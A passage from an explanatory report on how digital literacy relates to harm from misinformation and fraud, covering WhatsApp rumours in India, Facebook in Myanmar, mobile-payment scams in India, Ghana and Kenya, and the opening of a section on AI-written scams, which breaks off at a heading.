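In 2018, false rumours spread on WhatsApp in India that strangers were coming to kidnap children. The rumours set off a series of mob attacks and killings, which led WhatsApp to restrict forwarding, according to Techyes' *Whatsapp forwarding limit five messages misinformation battle*.

Many of the victims were outsiders in the places where they died. In one of the worst attacks, in July 2018, villagers in the Dhule district of Maharashtra killed five men from a nomadic community. Better digital skills would not have saved these men, because it was the villagers who had believed the rumour. In the formula for expected loss, the contacts and the susceptibility were the villagers', but the loss fell on the victims. A count of harm by the victims' own digital literacy would therefore miss how the villagers' susceptibility contributed to the deaths.

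Researchers know much less about who spread the rumours. Only the sender and recipients can read WhatsApp's encrypted messages, so researchers can't match forwards to survey answers as Guess and colleagues did with Facebook posts. The American findings on age and party may not apply to these rumours. A warning about kidnappers favours no party, and it tends to come from a relative or neighbour, with no headline or web address to check. Someone who half doubts the warning may still forward it because it might save a child and a false alarm seems harmless.

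### Trials of lessons in spotting false news

If people spread rumours because they believe them, teaching them to judge claims might help. The simplest lesson researchers have tried is Facebook's list of ten tips, such as being sceptical of headlines and looking closely at web addresses. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested the tips in the United States and India. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2021) tested one-hour lessons in people's homes in the Indian state of Bihar, and *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a four-month course for teenagers there. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* (Moore and Hancock, 2022) evaluated an online course for older Americans.

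| Trial | Participants | Dose | Effect on telling true from false | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, Lerner and colleagues, United States | 4,907 adults in a national sample | Ten written tips | Improved | Several weeks |
| Guess, Lerner and colleagues, India online | Highly educated internet users | Ten tips | Improved | Gone within weeks |
| Guess, Lerner and colleagues, rural India | Adults in a largely rural area | Ten tips | None found | – |
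| Badrinathan | 1,224 people in Bihar | One hour, in person | None on average | – |
| Amar and colleagues | 13,500 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages | Four months of classes | Improved | At least four months |
| Moore and Hancock | 145 older Americans who took the course | One hour, online | Improved | Not established |

In the American trial, brief exposure to the tips lowered belief in false headlines by about 0.20 on a four-point scale. It also lowered belief in mainstream headlines, by about 0.05. Lyons and colleagues reanalysed the data and found no sign that people over 60 benefited more than people under 30. If older people had lacked the skill the tips teach, we would expect them to have benefited most.

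Sirlin and colleagues report that the tips did not change sharing intentions in either country, even where they improved people's judgement of news. This fits their own finding that digitally literate people are no more selective than others about what they share. The tips would therefore do little to help a platform reduce the spread of false news.

The tips may have failed in rural India because they suit people who regularly read news on the web. They include inspecting a web address, reading a site's "About" page and searching for the origin of a photo. This advice is much less useful to people who rarely use social media, as was common in the rural sample, or who mostly receive text, pictures and voice messages on WhatsApp. The people with the least digital experience gained the least, so the lesson would, if anything, have widened the gap between skilled and unskilled users.

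In Badrinathan's trial during India's 2019 elections, a longer, hour-long lesson in person did not make people better at identifying misinformation on average. It may even have backfired with some of them, as a summary of the study warns of perverse effects among partisans who saw false stories that suited their side. An hour with a visitor may make people defensive about a story they like without changing how they judge it.

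The classroom trial in Bihar was much more ambitious. Amar and colleagues worked with a state government agency on a curriculum that taught skills, tried to shift norms and covered health misinformation. Students met in community libraries, according to ThePrint. Among students who did not get the lessons, more than half believed that exorcism can cure snakebites and over 60% believed that cow urine can cure Covid-19, one of the researchers wrote in The Wire's *Can media literacy help battle misinformation*.

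Students in the programme became significantly better at telling true from false health information. They also relied more on science when making health choices and less on unreliable news sources. The comparisons included everyone assigned to the programme, even any who skipped classes, so the results don't just reflect the keenest students. The gains were still there four months after the course and extended to political stories, which the lessons had not focused on. The students' parents also improved, although they had taken no classes.

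The most obvious difference between the two Bihar trials is that the successful course lasted four months and the unsuccessful one an hour. But the successful course also taught teenagers, mainly about health, while the other taught adults about misinformation during an election, when they had more reason to defend their party. Teenagers may also find it easier than adults to change their minds, and a course with classmates and official backing is probably more persuasive than a single visit. The teenagers' improvement on political stories suggests that topic isn't the whole explanation. Only a trial that gave adults a similarly long course could show how much the extra hours matter.

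Such a trial would be hard to run, because adults don't sit in classrooms. Schoenberger's article on the study reports this as one worry about extending the results, and another is that governments may not want to teach the subject if politicians benefit from misinformation. The gains among parents suggest that children can partly solve the first problem by taking lessons home, but this helps only households with a child in the programme, not older people living alone. The researchers plan to compare two ways of teaching in Brazilian schools.

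Moore and Hancock did reach older adults, but those people had chosen to take MediaWise for Seniors, a self-directed course from the Poynter Institute, an American journalism school. The study included 145 people who took the course before the 2020 election, according to Poynter (2020). They became better at judging headlines than a comparison group that had not taken it.

To allow for differences in motivation, the researchers also compared the course takers with people in the comparison group who said they would be willing to take such a course. The course takers still did better, according to PopSci's *Skills that can help older adults correctly ID fake news*. But saying you would take a course is different from enrolling, and the least confident internet users are unlikely to do either. Because of such doubts, Moore, Tran and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment with 1,600 people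 to test whether the course itself causes the improvement and whether the improvement lasts.

The trials give some reason to think that people can learn to judge news better, and that a short lesson works best for experienced web users. The least experienced probably need much more time. As with these lessons, it is unclear who would turn up for training in recognising scams and AI fakes. Even a good course would protect the potential victims of a rumour like the one about kidnappers only if most of their neighbours had taken it.

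### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

WhatsApp responded to the killings by limiting message forwarding, which did not require users to learn anything. Users had been able to forward a message to up to 256 chats at once. The company cut this to 20 and then to five, according to MIT Technology Review's *Limiting message forwarding on WhatsApp helped slow disinformation*. WCBE, an American public radio station, reports that WhatsApp tested the restriction in India in 2018 before extending it worldwide in 2019. Around the same time, WhatsApp began labelling forwarded messages.

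The label helps only people who notice it and know what it implies, whereas the limit is a default protection, meaning it works without the user having to notice or decide anything. It slows down a careless teenager and a frightened grandparent equally, and it also protects people who don't own a phone.

The forwarding limit restricts each act of forwarding, not the total number of people a message can reach. At the time, a WhatsApp group could have up to 256 members, so five groups could hold 1,280 people, each of whom could forward the message again. A rumour keeps growing as long as each person who forwards it prompts, on average, more than one other person to do the same. If each forwarder sends it to five full groups, just over one in 1,280 readers must forward it for the rumour to keep growing, compared with just over one in 5,120 for 20 full groups.

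Real groups are usually smaller and have members in common, so a larger share of readers must forward a rumour to keep it spreading. If everyone forwards to as many groups as the app allows, cutting the limit from 20 to five still roughly quadruples that share. This could stop a dull rumour, but a message about kidnappers may alarm so many readers into forwarding it that it keeps spreading under either limit. A determined user can also forward the same message several times, to five chats at a time.

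WhatsApp said in April 2020 that its limits had reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide. That month it tightened the limits so that users could forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already gone through a chain of five or more forwards. It later reported a 70% fall in the number of such messages. These are the company's own figures, and they count forwards of every kind, including jokes, prayers and accurate news. They don't show how many fewer people saw a dangerous rumour, let alone how many attacks the limits prevented.

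Independent researchers could not watch private messages spread, so they had to use a model. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues simulated rumours spreading like an infectious disease, using data from WhatsApp in Brazil, India and Indonesia. In the simulations, forwarding limits delayed the spread of messages considerably but could not stop highly viral ones from spreading through public groups. This result depends on how willing people are to forward a message, and that willingness may be unusually high during a panic.

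Limits of this kind might work better on open platforms, where a few accounts spread most of the false news. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues argue that a cap on retweets could remove much of people's exposure to fake news on Twitter while affecting only a tiny fraction of users. Nobody outside WhatsApp can tell whether forwarding there is that concentrated. If thousands of worried parents each forward a warning once, a cap on heavy forwarders would barely slow its spread.

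How much a delay helps depends on the rumour. A few hours may be enough for the police to reach a village before a mob forms, and a correction has a better chance of working if it arrives before most people have heard the rumour. A false cure for snakebite can do as much harm next month as it does today, so delaying it helps much less.

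## Facebook's arrival in Myanmar

In Myanmar, millions of people got their first phone, internet connection and Facebook account at almost the same time. Over the next few years, hatred of Muslims spread widely on Facebook, and in 2017 the army drove most of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. When local activists warned Facebook about this hatred, the company blamed its users' lack of digital literacy. Many users did lack it, but better skills would probably have done little against the propaganda the army was running.

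### How Facebook became the internet

The army had ruled Myanmar for nearly fifty years when a political transition began in 2011. Kyaw's *Facebooking in Myanmar* (2019) counts only 500,000 internet users that year, in a country of more than 50 million people. One obstacle was the price of a SIM card, which Rio's *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* (2020) puts at about $200 as late as early 2014, more than an average household spent in a month. Two foreign phone companies, Telenor and Ooredoo, entered the market that year, and the price fell to about $1.50. By January 2019 there were 21 million internet users, and Kyaw describes all of them as active on Facebook.

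Shops sold smartphones with the Facebook app already installed. For a small fee, a clerk would also set up one or more accounts, including the passwords. Global Voices reports that some phone companies sold data packages that made Facebook free or nearly free to use. In 2016, Facebook and the state-owned phone company also launched Free Basics, a limited free version that lasted until 2017. Facebook already had 7.5 million users in Myanmar by November 2015, so Free Basics cannot explain how Facebook came to dominate.

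People in Myanmar probably relied on Facebook because there was little else to use. Most Burmese-language content and services were on Facebook, where people booked bus tickets and doctors' appointments. Few users had experience with a web browser. When the president resigned in March 2018, his office announced it first on its Facebook page. Environmental Peacebuilding's *The Facebook-Loving Farmers of Myanmar* describes interviews in villages that had strong 3G signals but often no running water or electricity. Almost all the farmers used Facebook, mainly for news, and none had heard of Twitter.

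### What new users did not know

Many people accepted friend requests from strangers, shared their passwords, or opened a new account whenever the app logged them out. Rio, who worked at a technology hub in Yangon, argues that these habits made people easy targets for scams and harassment. The army and nationalist groups probably also used such friend requests to monitor people and recruit supporters.

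It is less clear that users thought someone had vetted what they read. A government censor checked everything before publication until 2012, so readers might have expected the same of Facebook. But people in Myanmar interviewed for *Poison If You Don't Know How to Use It* (Whitten-Woodring, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) knew that Facebook carried false and extreme posts. Most had no effective way of checking a story and relied on rules of thumb. Most also preferred sources that confirmed their views, and they dismissed foreign coverage of the Rohingya crisis as biased.

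In a survey of young people in conflict-affected areas, 87.4% used Facebook and 58% read news on social media, according to *Social media use by young people in conflict-ridden Myanmar* (2020). They knew about fake news and often tried to check stories, but they did so on Facebook itself, which is unreliable if one organisation runs several of the pages repeating a story. Save the Children found that many also replied to hateful posts with "haha" or an emoji, unaware that any reaction could make Facebook show the post to more people.

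These studies suggest that people could operate Facebook but had trouble judging what it showed them and did not understand how it worked. However, none of the studies tested this by giving users a task, and Kyaw (2020) objects in *Don't Underestimate Facebook Users in Myanmar* that outsiders overlooked users' growing digital literacy.

Knowing how to report a post would not have helped much. *Rohingya crisis*, an account by Myanmar digital-rights activists on myanmarinternet.info, explains that Facebook had no Burmese reporting tool until late 2014 and too few people to review the reports. The system often closed unread reports with a notice that the post did not break the rules. If someone opened a photo and pressed "report the post", Facebook reviewed only the photo, even when the threat was in the caption. It did not fix this fault until mid-2020.

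### What Facebook failed to do

Facebook hired its first Burmese-speaking moderator in 2013 and had four by the general election of November 2015, or nearly 2 million users per moderator. It had "dozens" by April 2018. Activists sent most of their urgent warnings in the evening, when the managers in Australia who ran the Myanmar market were asleep.

Software did not make up for the lack of human reviewers. Of the hate speech Facebook removed in late 2017, it had found only 13% before a user reported it. One difficulty was that many phones in Myanmar encoded Burmese letters in Zawgyi, a local system, instead of Unicode, the international standard, and software built to read one misreads the other. *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the consultancy BSR, recommended that the company keep supporting the country's move to Unicode. A simpler method also failed.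 In May 2017 Facebook removed posts containing "kalar", a slur against Muslims of South Asian descent, and so also removed posts about chickpeas and chairs, whose Burmese names include the same word.

Facebook had plenty of warning. Activists first raised the problem with its executives at a conference in November 2012. In 2014 a false story about a rape, shared by the nationalist monk Wirathu, set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people, and the government blocked Facebook. The next year an employee at Facebook's headquarters asked Matt Schissler, a visiting researcher, whether a genocide of the Rohingya was possible, and he said it was.

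Facebook responded by translating its rules and paying for videos about online behaviour. The activists say it told them that "people lack digital literacy" and weren't reporting enough, while they kept answering that organised groups were behind the posts. The activists and Rio, who sent one of the warnings, are parties to this dispute, but UN investigators had the same experience. Facebook brushed them off five times when they tried to get it to act on calls to murder a human rights worker, according to The Intercept's *Facebook brushed off the UN five separate times over calls for murder* (2018).

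### What the investigators concluded

The army began its "clearance operations" in August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked security posts. TIME reports that at least 6,700 people died in the first month and that nearly 700,000 became refugees.

In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the UN's fact-finding mission, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission was more careful in its written findings later that year. It called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate and the company's response "slow and ineffective", as CyberScoop reports. The mission had no doubt that hate speech had raised tension and made people more receptive to calls for violence, according to Lawfare's *Facebook's Role in the Genocide in Myanmar*. But it said that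 the extent to which Facebook posts had led to actual violence still needed examining.

Facebook admitted that it had been too slow to act. On the day the mission first published its findings, the company banned the army's commander-in-chief, along with pages and accounts followed by almost 12 million people.

Facebook paid for BSR's work, but BSR kept editorial control. It consulted about 60 people. According to BSR's summary, most of the population was still developing digital literacy, and a minority of users were trying to undermine democracy and incite violence. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough but said it could not fix the situation alone. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) criticized BSR for sidestepping the hard questions raised by the UN.

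Amnesty International was more critical in 2022. It argued that the volume of anti-Rohingya posts had created a significant risk of violence, and that Facebook's ranking algorithms were partly responsible for spreading them.

### Did low digital literacy cause the violence?

Inexperienced users may have believed posts that others would have doubted, and spread them by reacting to them. But the army's propaganda, long-standing hostility to the Rohingya and Facebook's algorithm could each have produced a similar result among more skilled users.

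The army and Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist movement, campaigned on Facebook from as early as 2012. Rio cites a New York Times investigation which found that as many as 700 officers worked in the army's social media units, and that the army secretly ran entertainment pages that mixed propaganda with celebrity gossip and beauty tips. Facebook removed 593 pages, 32 groups and 226 accounts for such covert activity in 2018 and 2019. Users taught to spot fake accounts would hardly have done better, since Facebook knew far more than any user could about who controlled these pages and still took years to act.

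In September 2017 two chain messages spread on Facebook Messenger. One told Buddhists that Muslims were planning a jihad on 11 September, and the other told Muslims that Buddhist nationalists would attack them the same day. Both asked people to pass the warning on, much like the kidnapping rumours in India, but civil society groups suspect that the army started the Myanmar messages.

Hostility to the Rohingya is much older than Facebook. The government stopped issuing them new citizenship cards in the 1970s, and the army carried out campaigns against them in 1978 and 1991–92. *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant* (Samet, Arriola and Matanock, 2025) reports a 2018 survey that asked 4,280 people across Myanmar whether it was acceptable to work with, live near or marry someone of another ethnicity or religion. Facebook users were less intolerant than non-users, and frequent users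 were no more intolerant than other users.

This is good evidence against the idea that Facebook made a tolerant country hateful, but it doesn't show that Facebook did no harm. Its users were younger, more urban and more educated than other people, so they might have been even more tolerant without it. Users also passed on what they read there to family and friends who were offline. Someone who would work alongside a Muslim may still have supported the army's operation against the Rohingya.

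Tähtinen (2024), in *When Facebook Is the Internet*, compared areas with and without mobile coverage, using coverage as a stand-in for access to Facebook. Conflict was no more likely or intense in areas with coverage, except in the region of the Rohingya crisis, where there were signs that it was slightly more likely. An earlier version of the paper (2021) found that Facebook reduced conflict on average, so the result seems sensitive to the method. The comparison would also miss violence that propaganda encouraged from a distance, for example by leading people in Yangon to support a campaign hundreds of kilometres away.

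In 2014, activists in Myanmar created stickers that people could put under hateful posts to object to them. The activists later found that Facebook's ranking algorithm gave stickers a lot of weight, so each sticker helped the hateful post reach more people. Nobody outside Facebook knows how much of these posts' audience came from ranking.

Some of the harm may not have depended on anyone believing a falsehood. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* argues that researchers have focused too narrowly on posts about the Rohingya. Rio describes how trolls threatened critics of the army and published their addresses, which led others to censor themselves. A digitally skilled person has as much reason to fear this as anyone else.

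The following evidence would help separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Low digital literacy | Tests of users' skills, matched to what they saw and shared | Among people who saw the same posts, the less skilled believed and shared more |
| Covert propaganda | Records of who ran each page and how many people saw its posts | Army-run pages supplied much of the hate that people saw |
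| Ranking algorithm | Audiences for the same posts with and without ranking | Ranking gave hateful posts a much larger audience |
| Older hostility | Surveys of attitudes before and after phones arrived | Hostility was already high and did not grow faster in areas that got coverage first |

Facebook should have much of the evidence on pages and audiences, and it promised to preserve for investigators the content of pages it had removed (Facebook, 2018). UN investigators have since examined 10,000 posts from the second half of 2017 on 43 pages and concluded that the hate campaigns were coordinated, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). That supports the second explanation, but it does not show how many readers the posts persuaded, and nobody can now test what users knew in 2017.

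The aftermath of the army's February 2021 coup offers a rough test of whether people had believed the army because they lacked the skills to check its claims or because they trusted it. In *Can Pandora's Box Be Closed?*, Thawnghmung, Whitten-Woodring and colleagues (2026) interviewed 53 people, mostly aged 26 to 40, and found that many no longer considered government-controlled media credible. The researchers attribute this to the army's brutality and its attempts to cut off information. The sample is small and unusually skilled, but the change suggests that whom people trusted mattered at least as much as their ability to check a story. American research on partisanship and false news suggests the same.

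Low digital literacy probably made the propaganda easier to spread, but there is little reason to think the army would have spared the Rohingya if Facebook's users had been more skilled. The Rohingya's own digital skills could not have protected them either.

### What changed after 2018

Facebook hired more reviewers and a policy team for Myanmar, and built software to detect hate speech in Burmese. By the third quarter of 2018, Facebook was finding 63% of the hate speech it acted on before anyone reported it. That figure excludes the hate speech Facebook missed, so it is little evidence of how much remained. Rio found in 2020 that the software was still inaccurate and often penalised people who had broken no rule.

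The ban on the army was also incomplete. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic's *Beyond the Coup in Myanmar* notes that Facebook gave a platform in 2020 to an army information team that later played a prominent part in the coup. After the coup, Facebook at first left up at least 23 army-run pages and profiles but reduced their distribution. The army blocked Facebook within days of taking power, but many people got around the block with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Pro-army propaganda has continued on Facebook, Telegram, YouTube and TikTok, according to K4DM's *Deadly Posts* (2025).

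The best recent test of Facebook's moderation in Myanmar comes from Human Rights Myanmar, which followed 232 hateful posts between August 2025 and July 2026. More than half targeted the Rohingya. Within a month 132 posts had disappeared, although users may have deleted some themselves. The group then reported the other 100 from ordinary accounts inside Myanmar, and Facebook removed three. It removed another 13 after appeals, which left 84 of the original posts (36%) online.

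The posts were not a random sample, and the group left out the most dangerous ones because it reported them immediately. Still, Facebook clearly removes far more than it could have with four moderators. Users who have learned to recognise and report hate speech gain much less from the change, since Facebook rejected 89 of the 100 reports and never answered eight.

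## Mobile payments for first-time users in India, Ghana and Kenya

In India, Ghana and Kenya, people's first digital account was often a payment account on a phone. These accounts let people with no bank nearby store and send money, but they also gave fraudsters and dishonest agents new ways to take it. Some people lose money because they don't know one fact, such as what a PIN does or what the official fee is. Teaching them that fact can help, and so can changing the system so that they don't need to know it.

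### The "collect request" trick

India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), run by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), moves money instantly between bank accounts through apps such as Google Pay and PhonePe. The number of digital payments in India grew 38-fold in a decade, while their total value more than tripled, according to *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank. The average payment is therefore roughly a tenth of its former size, which suggests that people now use their phones for small purchases they used to make in cash.

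UPI users could request money as well as send it. A "collect request" appeared in the other person's app, and that person paid by approving it and entering their UPI PIN.

Fraudsters used collect requests to make people pay when they expected to be paid. Axis Bank's *Avoid UPI Frauds* describes a fraudster who poses as a buyer for something advertised on a sales website. The fraudster agrees to pay, but sends the seller a collect request for the price and persuades them to approve it with their PIN. The money then leaves the seller's account. In the bank's other example, a caller who claims to work for PhonePe tells a customer that he has earned ₹9,999 in cashback by using the app so much. The caller says that to claim it, he has to open a request for ₹9,999 and enter his PIN. RBI has warned that some fake requests came with a message telling people to enter their PIN to receive money.

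The app gave victims a clue, because a user has to go to the request and choose "pay" before entering the PIN, according to NPCI's *Clarification on the Jumped Deposit Scam* (2025). But the caller's story may have sounded reasonable to someone new to digital payments, since people also enter a PIN to withdraw money from a cash machine.

Both victims in the bank's examples could use their phones well enough. The seller had put goods online, and Mr Sharma found it believable that he was a heavy user. But they didn't know that nobody needs a UPI PIN to receive money. Google teaches this in *Protecting against fraud*, a help page that tells users to pay attention to whether money is coming in or going out.

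### Removing the feature

A warning like Google's helps only people who have seen it, remember it and trust it over a caller who is hurrying them. NPCI also changed the system, first by limiting requests between individuals to about ₹2,000 (a little over $20). Under that limit, Mr Sharma would have had to approve five requests for the caller to get the full amount. Eastern Mirror's *NPCI bans P2P collect requests in UPI from October 1* reports that these frauds were common in UPI's early days and fell sharply after the limit, but gives no numbers.

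In July 2025 NPCI went further and told all banks and payment apps to stop processing person-to-person collect requests by 1 October (The Week, *NPCI to stop UPI P2P 'collect requests' from Oct 1*, 2025). Honest users lost a convenient way to remind friends and relatives of debts, though they can still send a message. Businesses can still send collect requests (Angel One, *NPCI To End UPI Person To Person Collect Requests From October*, 2025).

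The ban is a default protection, like WhatsApp's limit on forwarding, but it is stricter because fraudsters can't work within a lower limit. It is hard to tell how much fraud the ban prevented, because the earlier ₹2,000 limit may already have stopped most of these frauds. National totals don't show the ban's effect either, because they combine every kind of cyber fraud. Reported cases rose from 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, according to KNN India's *RBI Proposes New Safeguards To Curb Rising Digital Payment Frauds* (2026), and the ban covered only the last three months of that period.

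Four months after the ban, PhonePe was still warning customers about payment requests that people approve thinking they are receiving money (Tavane, 2026, *Jumped Deposit Scams*). The company may just be repeating old advice, or fraudsters may now be posing as businesses. Comparing complaint counts for each type of request before and after October 2025 would show which. Even if the trick has disappeared, the fraudsters can still phone the same victims with a different story.

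### "Digital arrest"

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) cannot use design changes to eliminate a fraud in which victims know they are sending money. In a "digital arrest", which does not exist in Indian law, callers pose as police or other officials, usually on video, and accuse the victim of a crime such as money laundering. They order the victim to stay on the call, tell nobody and transfer money, supposedly so that the authorities can check it.

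These scams have caught highly educated people too. In 2024 the head of a large textile company lost ₹70 million to callers who staged a fake online hearing of the Supreme Court. The callers exploit fear of the authorities rather than a lack of digital skill, so what would protect people is mostly knowing how the police and courts work. Digital skill may make the fraud easier, since someone who can transfer large sums from home doesn't have to see a bank clerk who might question the transfer.

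The last row of the table below shows the government's latest figures on digital arrest scams, which it reported to the Supreme Court, as given in Hindustan Times' *21,900 digital arrest complaints registered till Sept* (2026). The other rows show cyber fraud of all kinds in 2025. The overall total comes from News On AIR's *Reserve Bank of India suggests new safety measures to prevent digital frauds* (2026), and the figures for women and senior citizens come from *Cyber Fraud* (2026), a news agency report on data given to parliament. The averages are losses divided by complaints.

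| | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cyber fraud, 2025 | about 2.8 million | ₹229 billion | ₹82,000 |
| Women, 2025 | 463,114 | ₹37.6 billion | ₹81,000 |
| Senior citizens, 2025 | 103,488 | ₹40.1 billion | ₹387,000 |
| Digital arrest, January to August 2026 | over 21,900 | about ₹6.5 billion | ₹295,000 |

The average digital arrest scam costs its victim more than three times as much as the average cyber fraud, which suggests that many of the victims have substantial savings. But officials say these scams account for just under 8% of the ₹530 billion that Indians lost to cyber fraud over six years, according to Sharma's *Citizens Lost Over ₹52,976 Crore To Cyber Frauds In 6 Years*.

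Older Indians resemble older Americans in these figures. They filed about 4% of the complaints but accounted for about 17% of the money. Women filed about one complaint in six, and their average loss was almost the same as the overall average. Women may use digital payments less than men do, or they may complain less often when they lose money. News reports added the losses of older people and women to get about ₹78 billion, which probably counts older women twice.

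Complaints about digital arrest scams have fallen steeply. *SC issues fresh directives against digital arrest scams* (2026) gives 123,672 for 2024 (about 10,300 a month), 58,249 for 2025 (about 4,900 a month) and 16,377 for the first half of 2026 (about 2,700 a month). There were roughly 5,500 more in July and August 2026, about the same monthly rate as in the first half of the year, so the decline seems to have levelled off.

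The Supreme Court took up the problem only in October 2025, so its orders cannot explain much of the drop between 2024 and 2025. The script may have become too well known, since "the police don't arrest people by video call" is an easy warning to remember and pass on. But fraudsters may also have switched to other stories, in which case the same victims would now be counted under another type of fraud.

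### What the court and the central bank did

India's Supreme Court took up digital arrest scams after an older couple wrote to say they had lost their savings to one, according to Mohanty (2026), *SC issues 13-point directions to fight digital arrest scams*. In December 2025 it put the Central Bureau of Investigation in charge of investigating the scams and ordered phone companies to cooperate. In August 2026 it gave the Reserve Bank of India four weeks to set out how banks should deal with "mule" accounts, which criminals use to receive and move stolen money. It also asked officials to study time-based restrictions on audio and video calls, which could make it harder for scammers to keep someone on the line for hours.

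Other orders concern getting money back. In October the court said that a bank must compensate customers for fraud losses when its own checks had failed (The New Indian Express, *Banks must compensate digital fraud victims for loss if due-diligence failure established*, 2026). On 30 November it gave banks 48 hours to return frozen money once an authority orders its release, unless they give specific reasons in writing. Victims had complained of waiting weeks or months for money that investigators had already traced (Mohanty, *Digital arrest scams*, 2026).

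RBI's new compensation rule will mostly help people with small losses. From January 2027, eligible victims can claim up to ₹25,000, according to Business Today's *Lost money in a digital fraud?* (2026). Moneycontrol Hindi's *RBI ने बनाए नए नियम* (2026) adds that the rule covers up to 85% of a loss of ₹50,000 or less, even if the victim was careless, but only once in a lifetime. Someone who lost ₹2,000 could get ₹1,700 back. The average loss in a digital arrest is about six times the ₹50,000 limit, so many of those victims would get nothing under the rule. The rule still makes sense for new users with little money, for whom losing a few thousand rupees can be serious.

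RBI has been more hesitant about stopping payments before they go through. In April 2026 it proposed a one-hour delay on digital payments above ₹10,000. In November it dropped the mandatory delay, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). Its new draft would instead let customers name a trusted adult to approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses. If that person doesn't approve within an hour, the bank cancels the transfer.

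A digital arrest depends on isolating the victim, and a second person could break that isolation. But customers would have to set up this safeguard before they needed it, and people who are sure they would never fall for a scam probably won't. The April version was for people aged 70 and over. The November draft opens it to everyone but excludes UPI, the system used in the collect-request frauds.

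The draft would also require banks to offer a "Stop Switch", which blocks all new payments from an account, and to let customers set their own spending limits. MK reports in *RBI draft* that most of these measures would begin in July 2027. They would help cautious customers, but a mandatory delay would also have covered people who never open the settings menu. Britain, Singapore and Australia have made different choices about how far banks must step in.

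### Overcharging by agents in Ghana

Mobile money lets people keep and send money on a phone without a bank account. Users in Ghana rely on local agents, often shopkeepers, to turn cash into phone credit and back again. The fees are fixed, but many customers don't know them, so an agent can overcharge them.

The economist Francis Annan surveyed the whole mobile money market in a set of Ghanaian villages and estimated, in *Gender and Financial Misconduct* (2022), that agents charged more than the official rate in one of every four transactions. An earlier version (2021) put the figure at one in five. J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments, cites rates of agent misconduct as high as 32% in Uganda and 42% in Nigeria in its summary *Decreasing Mobile Money Vendor Misconduct through Information Sharing in Ghana*.

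Ignorance of the fees only partly explains overcharging. Annan randomly assigned customers to agents so that differences between agents would not just reflect their usual customers. Female agents were 37% more likely to overcharge than male agents. In the 2021 version of the paper, women were also nearly twice as likely as men to be overcharged. Male agents favoured male customers, while female agents treated other women worse. Annan links this to differences in empowerment and to beliefs about gender, which phone lessons would not change.

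*Misconduct and Reputation Under Imperfect Information* (Annan, 2023) found that programmes giving information to both sides of the market cut misconduct by 21 percentage points, or 72%, which implies a drop from about 29% to 8%. Market activity and consumer welfare improved as a result, apparently because overcharging had been discouraging people from using the service more.

This is a much better result than most lessons in spotting false news have achieved, probably because a fee is a single number that customers can check at the counter, and the agent is a neighbour who needs their business next week. The agent also now has to assume that any customer might know the price. Teaching people one checkable fact therefore seems worthwhile. But an anonymous caller posing as a police officer has no local reputation to protect, so the Ghanaian result is weak evidence that general training would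 protect people from scams by strangers. Because the programmes addressed both customers and agents, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from customers knowing more.

More competition also reduced overcharging, without customers having to learn anything. In another experiment in Ghana, researchers worked with two large providers to introduce new agents in a random selection of 136 low-income communities. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Increasing Mobile Money Competition Improves Services* reports less misconduct where the new agents set up. Customers who suspect they are being overcharged can do little about it if there is no other agent nearby.

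### Kenya, and what people gain from access

Kenya's best-known mobile money service is M-Pesa, which the phone company Safaricom launched in 2007. It works on basic phones and confirms each payment by text message. Fraudsters forge these messages to make it look as if money has arrived, then call the recipient to say it was sent by mistake and ask for it back. No money has arrived, so victims send their own. As with India's collect requests, victims are wrong about which way the money moved. Checking their balance would reveal the trick.

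It isn't clear whether people with basic phones are at greater risk than people with smartphones. Basic-phone users can't install a fake banking app or browse a fake trading site, but a forged text reaches them just as easily. Comparisons by education or gender would also have to separate exposure from susceptibility, as with the European fraud survey.

The evidence that access helps people is stronger. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack compared parts of Kenya where M-Pesa agents became common early with parts where they became common later. They estimated in *Science* in 2016 that the service had lifted about 194,000 households, or 2% of all households in Kenya, out of poverty. People became better able to save and to cope with setbacks, and some women moved from farming into business.

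The competition experiment in Ghana also found large gains. Household spending rose by 20% in communities with new agents, and people bought 10% more of their goods locally instead of travelling to a city. The share of businesses using digital payments rose by 18 percentage points, from about 58%. These communities already had mobile money, so the experiment measured the value of improving access to it rather than introducing it. The new agents also sold ordinary goods such as rice and cut their mark-ups by 27%, so part of the gain came from cheaper goods.

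Averages like these can hide severe losses, and a refund of ₹25,000 would not make up for losing one's life savings. But inexperienced people often have the most to gain from mobile money, so keeping them off it would be a poor way to protect them. In Ghana, agents overcharged women the most, while in Kenya, households headed by women benefited the most from M-Pesa.

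## AI-written scams and the people they reach

A "digital arrest" can keep a fraudster on a video call for hours, and a romance scam can take months of messages. This labor limits how many people fraudsters can pursue. AI could do much of it, so fraudsters might go after people who used to be too wary to be worth the effort, as well as those they already target. Experiments suggest that AI can already write to individuals about as persuasively as human experts can. There is much less evidence on whether people with weak digital skills suffer most from AI-written scams.

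### Why scam emails were so crude

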